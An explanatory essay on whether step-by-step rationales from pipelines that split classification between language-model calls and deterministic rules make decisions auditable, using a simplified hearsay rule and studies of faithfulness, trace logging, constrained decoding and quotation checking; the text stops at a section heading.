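# Whether step-by-step rationales from pipelines of rules and language models make classifier decisions auditable

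## What makes a classifier's decision auditable

A classifier is a computer program that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Other classifiers sort patients by whether they qualify for a clinical trial, or job applications by whether a recruiter should read them, and mistakes in these cases can do harm. The people affected by such a decision, and those responsible for it, want to know how the program reached it. In some cases the law gives them a right to know.

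Many recent classifiers rely on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The text given to the model is called the prompt. If the prompt contains a document, a list of classes and a request to choose one, the model's continuation serves as the classification. Such a classifier is easy to build but hard to inspect, because the model computes its answer from billions of numerical parameters, and no one can simply read the reasons for a decision from them.

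A *rule pipeline* divides the work of classification between an LLM and ordinary code. Each *model call* is one request to the LLM, with a fixed prompt and a fixed set of permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no". The pipeline records each reply as an *intermediate answer*. Code called the *rule executor* then computes the final class, or *verdict*, from those answers without calling the model. The *trace* is the full record of one decision: its inputs, prompts, model version, intermediate answers, rules and verdict. A *rationale* is the step-by-step justification that a reader sees, whether copied from the trace by code or written by a model. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) presents such a pipeline for fields in which decisions "must be auditable and justifiable". Whether a rationale meets that requirement depends on what an auditor needs to do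 with it.

### A simplified hearsay rule

Evidence law offers a compact example. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is roughly second-hand testimony. The definition in Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which U.S. Courts' *The Hearsay Rule* reproduces, covers a statement that the speaker "does not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing" and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". The statement can be spoken, written or a gesture, provided that the person meant it as an assertion. Reduced to something a rule executor can compute, this becomes:

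hearsay = made out of court AND asserts something AND offered to prove that assertion

Suppose that a witness in a trial over a road accident reports that a bystander said "the light was red". The report is hearsay if a party offers it to prove the colour of the light, but not if the party offers it to prove that the bystander was conscious, since any remark, true or false, would prove that. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks for language models, frames the question as whether the statement's truthfulness is essential to the purpose of introducing it.

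| Intermediate answer | To prove the light was red | To prove the bystander was conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Made out of court | yes | yes |
| Asserts something | yes | yes |
| Offered to prove that assertion | yes | no |
| Verdict | hearsay | not hearsay |

The bystander's words are the same in both columns, and so are the answers to the questions about the statement's place and content. Only the answer to the question about purpose differs. That question is the hardest to answer from the text because it depends on how the statement relates to what the party wants to show.

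Researchers have used this task repeatedly. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025) writes the rule as a logical formula, and *FramingQA* (2026) still uses the three-part test. Rule 801 also lists statements that fit the definition but do not count as hearsay, including certain earlier statements by a witness who is now testifying. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended that list, effective 1 December 2026. The simplified rule omits these exclusions, so a litigant could not rely on it, but it is good enough for studying what a trace can and cannot show.

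### Plausible and faithful explanations

The easiest way to get a rationale out of a language model is to ask for one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the usual arrangements. In predict-then-explain, the model answers from the input, then writes an explanation based on the input and the answer. In explain-then-predict, the model writes the explanation first, then answers from the input and the explanation. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also follows this second order.

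Free-text rationales are fluent whether they come before or after the decision, but neither order shows whether the rationale reflects how the model decided. A rationale written afterward cannot have contributed to the decision, although it may still describe it correctly. A rationale written first could have contributed, but the model still has the original input and can draw the answer directly from it without using the written steps.

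The standard terms for this problem come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then supplies explanations for another model's decisions. Training makes its output more like what people would write, but does nothing to tie that output to the decisions it is supposed to explain. They also imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. A clumsy explanation would at least make the judge wary. They argue that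 a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome in this situation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's true reasoning, since anyone who could recognise that reasoning would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people decide better without being even roughly right. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because good-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

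In the hearsay case, a model might write, "The remark only shows that the bystander was awake, so its truth does not matter." A law professor would give that explanation full marks. But the model could have written the same sentence whether it reached "not hearsay" by something like that reasoning or by matching the case to a textbook example in its training data.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will diverge somewhere from what the model does. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or kind of input. That seems right for explanations of a neural network, but one part of a rule pipeline's decision is simple enough to explain completely and exactly.

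### Faithful to the system, faithful to the model

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) presents a method in which a language model translates a question into a chain of small program steps, and a deterministic solver (code that always returns the same output for the same input) runs the chain to get the answer. The chain explains the answer faithfully because running it produced the answer. This guarantee does not cover the translation stage, which Lyu and colleagues call "still opaque", since nothing shows how the model got from the question to the chain.

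A rationale can be faithful in two ways. It has *system-level faithfulness* if the recorded rules computed the verdict from the recorded intermediate answers. It has *model-level faithfulness* if the reason recorded for a model's answer is what actually led the model to give that answer. Code can ensure system-level faithfulness, but it has no comparable control over what happens inside a model call.

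Neither property is the same as correctness. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar division of labour between a model and a solver, promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". System-level faithfulness doesn't require a correct formulation. If the model wrongly answers "yes" to the purpose question about the conscious bystander, the rule executor returns the wrong answer, "hearsay", but the trace still shows exactly how the system reached it. This kind of failure is easier to audit because the mistake is in one visible place.

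A more formal way to see the difference comes from Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They consider a prompt P, a written chain of reasoning C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt matters to the answer travels along the path P → C → A, with no shortcut from P to A. They draw three conditions from this:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning pins down the answer. In symbols, the entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once C is known, is low.
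- Completeness: given the reasoning, the prompt has almost nothing to add about the answer. The conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so that changing C can change A.

Here the source text is P, the intermediate answers are C and the verdict is A. The rule executor receives only the intermediate answers, so they fully determine the verdict and the source text adds no further information. Sufficiency and completeness therefore hold exactly, by construction. Necessity holds in the form the rule dictates. If only one answer is "no", changing it to "yes" changes the hearsay verdict, but if two answers are "no", changing one of them correctly leaves the verdict the same.

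The pipeline closes the shortcut from the text to the final verdict but leaves one open within every model call. Even if the pipeline asks for a reason before the "yes" or "no", the model can reach its answer from the text without using that reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and this applies to pipelines too. Even if a pipeline is designed to compute its verdict only from intermediate answers, a programmer might add a fallback that asks the model for the verdict whenever one of those answers is missing. The system's diagram would look the same, but the intermediate answers would no longer be guaranteed to determine the verdict.

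### Five things an auditor must be able to do

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish accountability, which is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility, from auditability, the property of the system that makes accountability possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from trustworthy evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability in similar terms: decisions must remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties. For a rule pipeline, these general definitions come down to five abilities. An auditor must be able to:

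1. replay the decision;
2. check each step against the source text;
3. confirm that the verdict follows from the steps;
4. correct a step and see the right effect;
5. learn why a step came out as it did.

A pipeline's rules are easy to replay, but its model calls are not, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* that their rule executor for clinical guidelines always gives the same decision path for identical inputs. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) concludes that an audit has to rest on a record made at the time, since rerunning the model is not a dependable way to find out what it did earlier. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, similarly propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records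 alone. For a pipeline, this means running the stored rules on the stored answers. The trace also has to identify the version of the rules, because a fuller hearsay pipeline that included the exclusions could give different verdicts on identical answers before and after the amendment of December 2026. Nian and colleagues treat the integrity of the evidence as the foundation for everything else, because a record that somebody can quietly alter is of little use in an audit.

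An auditor can check a step by reading the text. The auditor finds the bystander at the roadside in the testimony and agrees that the remark was "made out of court". The purpose question takes more legal skill, and two lawyers may disagree about a hard case, but they will be disagreeing about one narrow question with the relevant passage in front of them. These checks establish whether the answer is right, but not how the model reached it.

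To confirm that the verdict follows, the auditor applies the rule to the answers, by hand if need be. The main obstacle is a gap in the record. Nian and colleagues show that if a log omits a field on which a policy depends, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied with that policy, however many other events it contains. A hearsay trace with two "yes" answers and a blank has this defect. (With a "no" among the recorded answers, the blank would be harmless, because a single "no" already settles the verdict.)

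An auditor corrects a step by changing one recorded answer and holding the rest fixed, which is an *intervention*. If the auditor changes the purpose answer for the conscious bystander from "no" to "yes", the verdict must become "hearsay". Some interventions should leave the verdict unchanged. If the auditor instead changes only "made out of court" from "yes" to "no", the verdict must stay "not hearsay", and a pipeline that switched would be using something other than its rule.

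A trace records that the model answered "no" about the purpose, but not why. Some pipelines record more. The one that Sadowski and Chudziak built has the model write a short justification for every answer, citing the text, so that reviewers can identify "where interpretive judgments were made". The justifications do help reviewers find those judgments, but each is another free-text explanation from a language model and may not faithfully reflect why the model answered as it did. Ren and colleagues, writing about AI systems that trade securities, describe an agent's stated reasoning as "a claim to test, not a record". They rank it lowest among their kinds of audit evidence, level with what a company's management tells its auditors.

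Definitions of auditability tend not to address whether a model's stated reasoning matches its internal computation. Nian and colleagues give their auditor five questions, about the action, its circumstances, its compliance with policy, who was responsible for it and whether the records are reliable. They deliberately leave the model's internal states out of the required record. The Singapore Consensus goes further and recommends that developers log reasoning traces, including how retrieved information influenced decisions. But a log can only store what the model wrote about that influence, which may be inaccurate. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, checks whether a system's assessments stay consistent with the résumé and explicitly disclaims any finding about whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation. Researchers can test stated reasoning, but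 as Sun points out, they cannot directly observe the process itself, so every test relies on a proxy with its own assumptions.

An auditor can therefore complete every check successfully without learning why the model gave its answers. In the conscious bystander example, the answers were "yes", "yes" and "no", and the verdict was "not hearsay". The auditor can replay the decision, read the testimony and agree with each answer, recompute the verdict, and confirm that changing the purpose answer changes the verdict. But the model may have answered "no" only because the text mentions someone's state of consciousness, which it loosely associates with evidence that is not hearsay. If a witness reports a doctor's remark that "the patient was unconscious", and a party offers it to prove that the patient was unconscious, the remark is hearsay. A model that relies on this association will still answer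 "no".

An auditor who reads the doctor's case will catch the error, but would have no reason to expect it after reading only the bystander's case. How much the missing "why" matters therefore depends on how many decisions people check. If a lawyer reviewed every step of every trace, a right answer for a bad reason would do no harm, because the lawyer would catch all the wrong answers. But people mostly build classifiers because nobody has time for that much review.

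## How a rule pipeline produces a verdict and a trace

In one hearsay case from *LegalBench*, the disputed issue is whether Martin punched James, and the evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked him if he had. A small pipeline can decide this case with the simplified three-part rule.

### From text to verdict

The case is a single sentence. It opens with "On the issue of", names the issue, and gives the evidence after the first comma, so ordinary code can split it there. This works only because sentences in the dataset follow a few patterns. A court transcript would be harder to split. In *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, a model call instead picks out the issue, the statement and the claim it makes, and a mistake at this stage can make every later answer wrong.

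The pipeline then makes three model calls, one for each condition of the rule. Each prompt contains the two pieces of text, one question and a definition of its terms. The model must reply with "yes" or "no" and copy the words that support its answer. Software can force the reply into this format. Code searches the case for the copied words and rejects the reply if it cannot find them. This catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may still be irrelevant to the answer.

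The rule executor combines the three answers, and code inserts them into a fixed template to produce the rationale.

| Step | Source | Result | Words quoted from the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the text | code | one issue, one piece of evidence | |
| Made out of court? | model | yes | "by an officer on the scene" |
| Asserts something? | model | yes | "smiled and nodded when asked" |
| Offered to prove that assertion? | model | yes | "whether Martin punched James" |
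| Apply the rule | code | hearsay | |
| Write the rationale | code | "Hearsay, because all three conditions hold", followed by the answers and quotations | |

*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* prints a real trace for the same case, with five conditions instead of three and a written reason for each answer. All five answers are positive, so the formula gives "hearsay". The condition IntroducedFor concerns the issue the evidence bears on, but part of the model's reason for it is that the statement's value depends on the truth of what it asserts. That is the test for a different condition, ProvesTruth, so two findings that the trace lists separately may rest on a single judgment.

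A lawyer would also notice that none of the steps covers who is offering the evidence. Under the full Rule 801, the nod is not hearsay if Martin is a party to the case and his opponent offers it against him. The verdict could therefore be wrong even if every answer in the table is right. Laying out the steps like this at least makes the gap easy to spot.

### What a usable trace stores

The table is enough for someone who reads it on the day of the decision. A year later, the operator may have changed the prompts, the model and the rule. Ren and colleagues point out that an auditor who then replays a decision and gets a different answer cannot tell whether the cause is random variation, a new model version or a changed input. To be usable later, the trace must store:

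- the original text and the pieces into which the code split it;
- the full prompt and prompt version for every model call;
- the exact model version and its settings, including those that control randomness;
- each raw reply, before code extracted an answer from it;
- failed, rejected and retried calls, with the reason for each rejection;
- the version of the rule and of the code that executed it;
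- any answer that a person changed, along with the original;
- the time of each step and the version of the trace format itself.

Suppose the model first answers "no" to the purpose question about Martin, but supports this with words that do not occur in the case. The code rejects the reply and tries again, and this time the model answers "yes" with a genuine quotation. A trace that kept only the successful call would hide that the model had given both answers to the hardest question. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the raw run, the reason for excluding it and any replacement attempt. It also recommends distinguishing evidence withheld under a policy from evidence the system never captured, since both look blank to the reader.

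The settings do not make a model call repeatable. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing hazards, notes that a provider may return different text even when the user fixes the random seed. The tool relies instead on hashes, short fingerprints computed from a text, which change if anyone alters the text. It logs one line per model call, with a hash of the prompt and of the response. By default it stores only the hashes, to limit the data it retains. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a document is the original, but not to recreate a document that nobody kept. In the hearsay pipeline, an auditor with only hashes could not check any answer against the testimony.

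*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that the record must run unbroken from the input, through the outputs and checks, to the result the process accepted. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the record should be chronological and tamper-evident. A common way to do this is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next.

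*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) found more than 25 formats for such records, none of which covered all four infrastructure layers it considered. A related schema in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) has six groups of fields, including one for human overrides.

A pipeline can produce a complete trace and still reach the wrong decision. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, tested thirteen ways of answering questions about organisational policies on 600 tasks. One version of their system filled in every audit field and cited only documents it had retrieved, but it reached the right decision in 53.8% of tasks. Another version added code that could override the model. The code changed 401 of the 600 decisions, 181 from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong and 83 from one wrong answer to another.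 If a trace stored only the final decision, nobody could tell whether an error came from the model or from the override.

### Four ways to divide the work

Pipelines differ in how much of the decision they leave to a model. A trace can contain up to four links: from a written policy to the rules, from the case to the intermediate answers, from those answers to the verdict, and from the verdict to the rationale. A link is guaranteed if code produced one end from the other, because anyone with the stored versions can rerun the code and compare the results. If a model produced the link, it is only reported, and an auditor has to check it by other means.

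| Arrangement | Guaranteed | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes rules beforehand; only code runs on each case | from case data to verdict | from written policy to rules |
| Model supplies facts; code decides | from answers to verdict | from text to answers |
| Model fills in a checklist, then decides | none of the links to the verdict | from text to answers, and from answers to verdict |
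| Code decides; model explains afterwards | from case data to verdict | from verdict to explanation |

Access control suits model-written rules because a request to open a file already arrives as structured data. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) uses a model to translate written access policies into Rego, a programming language for such rules. The model first extracts elements such as the subject, action, resource and condition, then writes the code, which must compile and pass tests. Two runs on the same policy may produce different code, but once an organisation has chosen one version, the model plays no part in individual decisions.

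The risk of error then lies in translating the written policy into rules. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) loaded its compiled rules into a reference program from the US standards agency NIST, and the program gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests. However, under the less strict of two ways of exporting the rules, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) gave more access than the written policy states. The test could not have caught these errors because its expected answers came from the compiled rules, not the written policy.

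The hearsay pipeline needs a model for every case because testimony is not structured data. As in Sadowski and Chudziak's system, the model supplies facts and code decides. The clinical system of Lu and colleagues mostly works this way too. A model reads a patient's record and fills in fixed fields. Where the guideline requires a calculation, such as the stage of a cancer, the model extracts only the raw findings and code calculates the result. But models also helped to write the rules, which Lu and colleagues tested, reviewed and froze before the evaluation. A model writes the final recommendation and chooses among treatments when the guideline permits several, so in those cases the code guarantees only the shortlist. *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026) similarly uses a model to turn a guideline into a graph of questions in advance.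 A model then answers those questions for each patient while code follows the graph.

If a model fills in the checklist and then gives the verdict, the trace can look identical to one from a system in which code decides the verdict. Martin's case would still show three answers and "hearsay". But nothing forces the model's verdict to follow from the answers. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Chain* that models often fail to update their verdict when someone edits the checklist.

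A rulebook can be even further from the decision. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) have large models learn plain-language rules from labelled examples. One rule predicts that a hospital will readmit a cancer patient discharged while the disease is unstable, and lists exceptions. A large model then writes reasoning with the rulebook in its prompt, and a much smaller model learns from the examples whose reasoning ended in the right label. Further training deliberately takes the small model beyond the rules, and in use it receives only the text. Zhou and colleagues offer the rulebook as a global explanation of the classifier, and it may well be a good summary of what the classifier learned. But the classifier doesn't apply the rulebook when it makes a decision, so correcting a rule would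 not affect any decisions until somebody retrained the model.

When code decides and a language model only explains, a bad explanation cannot alter the verdict. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, uses this arrangement for industrial sensors. Conventional detectors decide whether an unusual reading reflects a real change in the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data. A language model then explains the decision in a few sentences. Code checks that the reply has the right format and length, names the detectors' cause and asserts no other, uses only numbers that occur in the evidence, and recommends a next check that suits the cause. If the reply fails, the operator sees a fixed template instead.

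Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed the checks. The four failures were all formatting errors on incidents whose cause the detectors had left undetermined, which is a small reason to keep failed calls. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted explanations himself and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. He acknowledges that the checks confirm only that a number occurs in the evidence, not that the model used it correctly. Two explanations gave the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the decision as the duration of a fault, and both passed. The detectors were also wrong about 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation for those incidents gave the wrong cause because the checks require explanations to agree with the detectors.

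Without such checks the results can be worse. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) built a system to describe credit-risk decisions as the literature recommends, and its narratives failed even a minimal test of faithfulness. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) observes that an explanation of a denied request can be faithful to the rules and still offer no recourse. For example, if an applicant fails two conditions, an explanation that mentions only one is true, but fixing that one will not change the outcome.

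### A pricing system with three levels of override

Working systems often combine these arrangements. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that prices group travel orders for a city's state-owned tourism company. The company has more than 1,000 active pricing policies, and 97% of the orders in the study arrived as screenshots of chat messages.

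A model first turns each pricing document into a tree. The branches are conditions in ordinary language, such as a season or a group size, and each path through the tree ends in exactly one unit price. The model copies prices from the document without calculating anything, and it may refer only to services in a catalogue that staff maintain. Before staff can publish a tree, it must pass six validators, which check that:

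- all required fields are present and the tree is well formed;
- billing units are compatible;
- prices are plausible and not negative;
- no rules contradict each other for the same customers and dates;
- every service exists in the catalogue;
- the conditions follow a fixed AND/OR format.

None of these validators compares the tree with the document. If the model miscopies the document's 60 as 80, the tree passes, and only a person reading it would find the mistake. Staff can inspect and edit every tree on screen.

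When an order comes in, a model extracts the dates, group size, customer and services. Code lists every way to combine those services into products on sale and discards trees for the wrong dates or customers. The model then selects one path through a remaining tree and points to the words in the order that support its choice. Code takes the unit price at the end of the path and calculates the total.

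Staff can override the result at three levels. They can choose another path in the same tree, switch to another tree, or change the inputs by correcting the list of services or combining the services into different products. Each correction therefore shows which step needed it, which makes it more informative than typing in a new price.

Zhang and colleagues report that staff edited the list of services in 47.9% of 3,842 screenshot orders and changed the combination of products in another 2.8%. Staff switched trees in 5.7% of the remaining 1,892 orders. Zhang and colleagues say the list needed frequent edits because tour coordinators often leave services out of an order or revise them after submitting it, not because the system made errors. That is plausible, but staff use the same override to fix services that the model extracted wrongly, and the published counts do not separate the two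 kinds of edit.

The unit price was right for 85.2% of 2,598 product prices from orders that needed none of these changes and had consistent dates and group sizes. The system made no "fatal numeric errors", meaning invalid units, wrong totals or prices that no validated tree contained. This guarantee is real but narrow, because if the model selects the full-price path for a group that qualifies for a discount, the code multiplies the wrong price correctly and the result does not count as fatal. Some of these mistakes can't be avoided from the text alone, since a discount may depend on a military ID that the order never mentions.

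The model's choice of path is the weakest part of this trace. The model makes a single choice that covers several conditions, so the system has no separate "yes" or "no" for each condition from which code could work out the path. An auditor of the radiology system could correct one such answer and watch the route change, but an auditor of the pricing system can only replace the whole path. Even so, the company cut its order team from 15–20 people to three, and the time per order from about ten minutes to under two.

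### Moving decisions from a model into rules

In June 2026, Meta described a system that gradually reduces the model's share of the work. The system classifies data assets, such as database columns and log fields, so that other software can apply the right privacy controls. Names alone are a poor guide because a field called "age" may hold a person's age, which needs protection, or how long a server should keep a temporary copy of a file.

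The system gathers evidence about each asset from source code, ownership records and data flows. If a versioned rule matches, code assigns the category. This settles about 85% of requests, usually within milliseconds. For the other 15%, a model receives a summary of the evidence for and against a category and proposes one, which takes roughly 400 times as much compute. Code first removes any existing privacy label from the summary so that the model can't copy it.

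New rules come from patterns in past decisions and in labels that people have reviewed. A pattern in a single field becomes a candidate if it covers at least two assets and at least 80% of them share a category. A combination of fields needs ten examples and 95% agreement. These thresholds are low because they are only used to choose rules for testing. Each candidate must then do well on reviewed examples that were not used to create it, and run on production-like traffic without affecting any decisions. A person must approve any rule that could change how Meta protects sensitive data. In one case, a broad rule would have let code handle more assets, but engineers found in the trial run that it missed more members of a sensitive class, so they narrowed it.

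Once a rule is in use, only code runs on the cases it covers, so an auditor can recompute those decisions exactly. The remaining cases are closer to the checklist arrangement, because the model both cites evidence and chooses the category. Meta returns both kinds of decision in the same format, with a category, a confidence score, a decision trace and the versions of the context, rules and prompt. The software that enforces privacy controls can therefore use a decision without checking where it came from.

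An auditor needs to know whether a rule or the model decided a case, and the field that names the matching rule records this. Cases can shift from the rules to the model without anyone intending it. In one deployment, a bug in the handling of removed fields stopped some rules from matching, and their cases went silently to the model. The visible symptom was that the share of cases settled by rules stopped growing even as engineers added more rules.

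Meta also reports using the stored trace and versions to reconstruct "exactly why" an asset had received its label, without running the model again. That is a fair description when a rule made the decision. If the model made it, the same records can show which evidence and prompt the model received and which category it returned, but the auditor has only the explanation the model generated for how it reached that category.

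## How a language model turns a text into fixed answers

The wording of a rule pipeline's questions and the limits on the model's replies affect how often the intermediate answers are right and how much of the model's uncertainty an auditor can see.

### The parts of a model call

The definition in each prompt guides how the model applies the terms of the question. Sadowski and Chudziak define an out-of-court statement as one "made outside the current trial/hearing" and list "told his brother" as a cue that suggests such a statement and "testified in court" as a cue that suggests otherwise.

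Such cues help with ordinary cases, but they can conflict with the definition. Suppose a party offers a transcript of someone's testimony from a different trial. The person spoke outside the current trial, so the right answer is "yes", but a model that relies on the cue will answer "no". Whoever writes the definitions therefore decides some cases in advance. Computer scientists, not lawyers, wrote the definitions in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*.

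If an answer is not on the permitted list, or code cannot find a quotation in the text, the pipeline can repeat the question or pass the case to a person. Asking one question at a time also reduces the risk that the model will fit its answers to the verdict it predicts, though it does not rule this out.

Instead of rejecting a bad reply afterwards, software can stop the model from writing anything that isn't on the list.

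### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. In constrained decoding, the software first masks (rules out) every token that would break the required format. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. In a simplified version of the formula that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give, the new probability of a token t is:

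P′(t) = P(t) / Z if t is allowed, and P′(t) = 0 if it is not

Here Z is the total probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a witness reports the bystander's remark about the red light, but the text barely indicates what the party wants to prove with it. On the purpose question, the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "unclear", 0.30 to "yes" and 0.15 to "no". If the pipeline allows only "yes" and "no", Z is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45.

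| Answer | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| unclear | 0.55 | 0 |
| yes | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67 |
| no | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 0.33 |

"Yes" is still twice as likely as "no", so the output contains no new information about the case. But if the software always picks the most likely token, the recorded answer changes from "unclear" to "yes". If it instead picks at random according to the probabilities, it records "yes" in about two runs out of three. A trace that records "yes" here looks the same as one from a case in which the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.99.

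Storing the probability of the chosen answer helps only a little, because the trace would show 0.67 rather than the original 0.30. Storing Z as well would show that more than half of the probability lay on answers the pipeline did not allow. A low Z needs careful interpretation, though, because it also occurs when the model would have started its reply with "The answer is".

Masking can also distort the probabilities of longer answers, because it works one token at a time. Suppose the permitted answers are "in court" and "out of court". The model gives "in" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "out" 0.4. After "in", it gives "court" only 0.1, because "doubt" is much more likely. The whole answer "in court" therefore has a probability of 0.06, against about 0.4 for "out of court". Rescaling the whole answers would give "in court" 0.06 / 0.46, or about 0.13. Masking token by token gives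 it 0.6, because "court" is the only word the software can pick after "in".

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods intended to produce the whole-answer probabilities. For complex formats, these methods can only approximate those probabilities. A pipeline with a short list of answers can avoid the problem by making each answer a single token.

### Offering "unclear" as an answer

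The natural response to the worked example is to add "unclear" to the list of allowed answers. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot make the right answer less likely, as long as the prompt and expected format stay the same and the right answer is allowed. When a text leaves the purpose open, the right answer is "unclear", so their proof doesn't apply to a list with only "yes" and "no".

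Their proof also counts a reply in the wrong format as a wrong answer. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the two errors have different consequences in an audited pipeline. Code catches a malformed reply and can send the case to a person, but it doesn't catch a wrong "yes" because the format is valid.

However, a model may choose "unclear" for reasons other than doubt. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic questions whose answers were all definitely true or false. Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" had a similar effect. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean", another irrelevant word, as a placeholder for uncertainty.

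When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option from the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability. This seems too strong, because guessing alone would get 50% and the models' accuracy on the full set was about 79%. If the models guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answers to only about a third of these questions. The models therefore abstained too often, but the questions they abstained on were harder than average. The three models were also lighter versions of their makers' systems, and the effect was weaker in larger models and small on questions with four options.

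Models given a third option can also choose it too rarely. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 fixed statements. "Not mentioned" was the right answer in 43.2% of the test cases, but a 9-billion-parameter model chose it in only 27.4% before any further training.

An answer of "unclear" can mean that the text doesn't address the question, or that it does but the model can't settle it. A rule may be able to use the first as a finding, but the second needs a person's judgement, so it makes sense to offer them as separate answers. The pipeline's operator can learn how readily the model chooses each available answer by testing it on cases with known answers.

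### What a checked quotation establishes

Models differ widely in how exactly they quote, and accuracy is a poor guide to this. In the contract study, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the models that Nayakanti and colleagues had not trained further, with 80.8% of its answers right. But when the contract contained evidence to quote, GPT-5.2 gave quotations that were all word-for-word in 48.7% of cases, the lowest rate of the six systems tested. Gemma-4-31B was slightly less accurate, at 78.6%, but its rate of exact quotation was 77.5%. A pipeline that rejected every answer with an inexact quotation would have rejected about half of GPT-5.2's answers in those cases, including many correct ones.

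A pipeline can loosen the check by ignoring differences in capitals or punctuation, or by accepting an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. Accepting an ellipsis is riskier, since the missing words might include "not". A correct answer of "not mentioned" is the most laborious to verify, because there is nothing to quote and an auditor has to read the whole document.

Even an exact quotation may not support the answer. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 synthetic clinical questions with relevant sections of medical guidelines, and asked for a quotation to back every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached exact or near-exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In a typical failure, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin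 "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but quoted a passage that recommended the aspirin without giving a starting date.

Another language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and it agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases. When the judging model searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence, Opus 5's figure rose to 85.1%. Most of Opus 5's claims therefore had support in those sections, but Opus 5 had quoted too little of the text.

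This should be easier in a rule pipeline, because each answer concerns a single condition, while a clinical sentence may contain several claims. Zhang and colleagues found less support for longer sentences, although length did not explain the whole difference between models. But some conditions don't rest on any single phrase. For Martin's nod, the quotation for the purpose question was "whether Martin punched James", which identifies the disputed issue. The auditor still has to work out that the nod is relevant to that issue only if what Martin asserted by nodding is true.

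### Valid format, missing content

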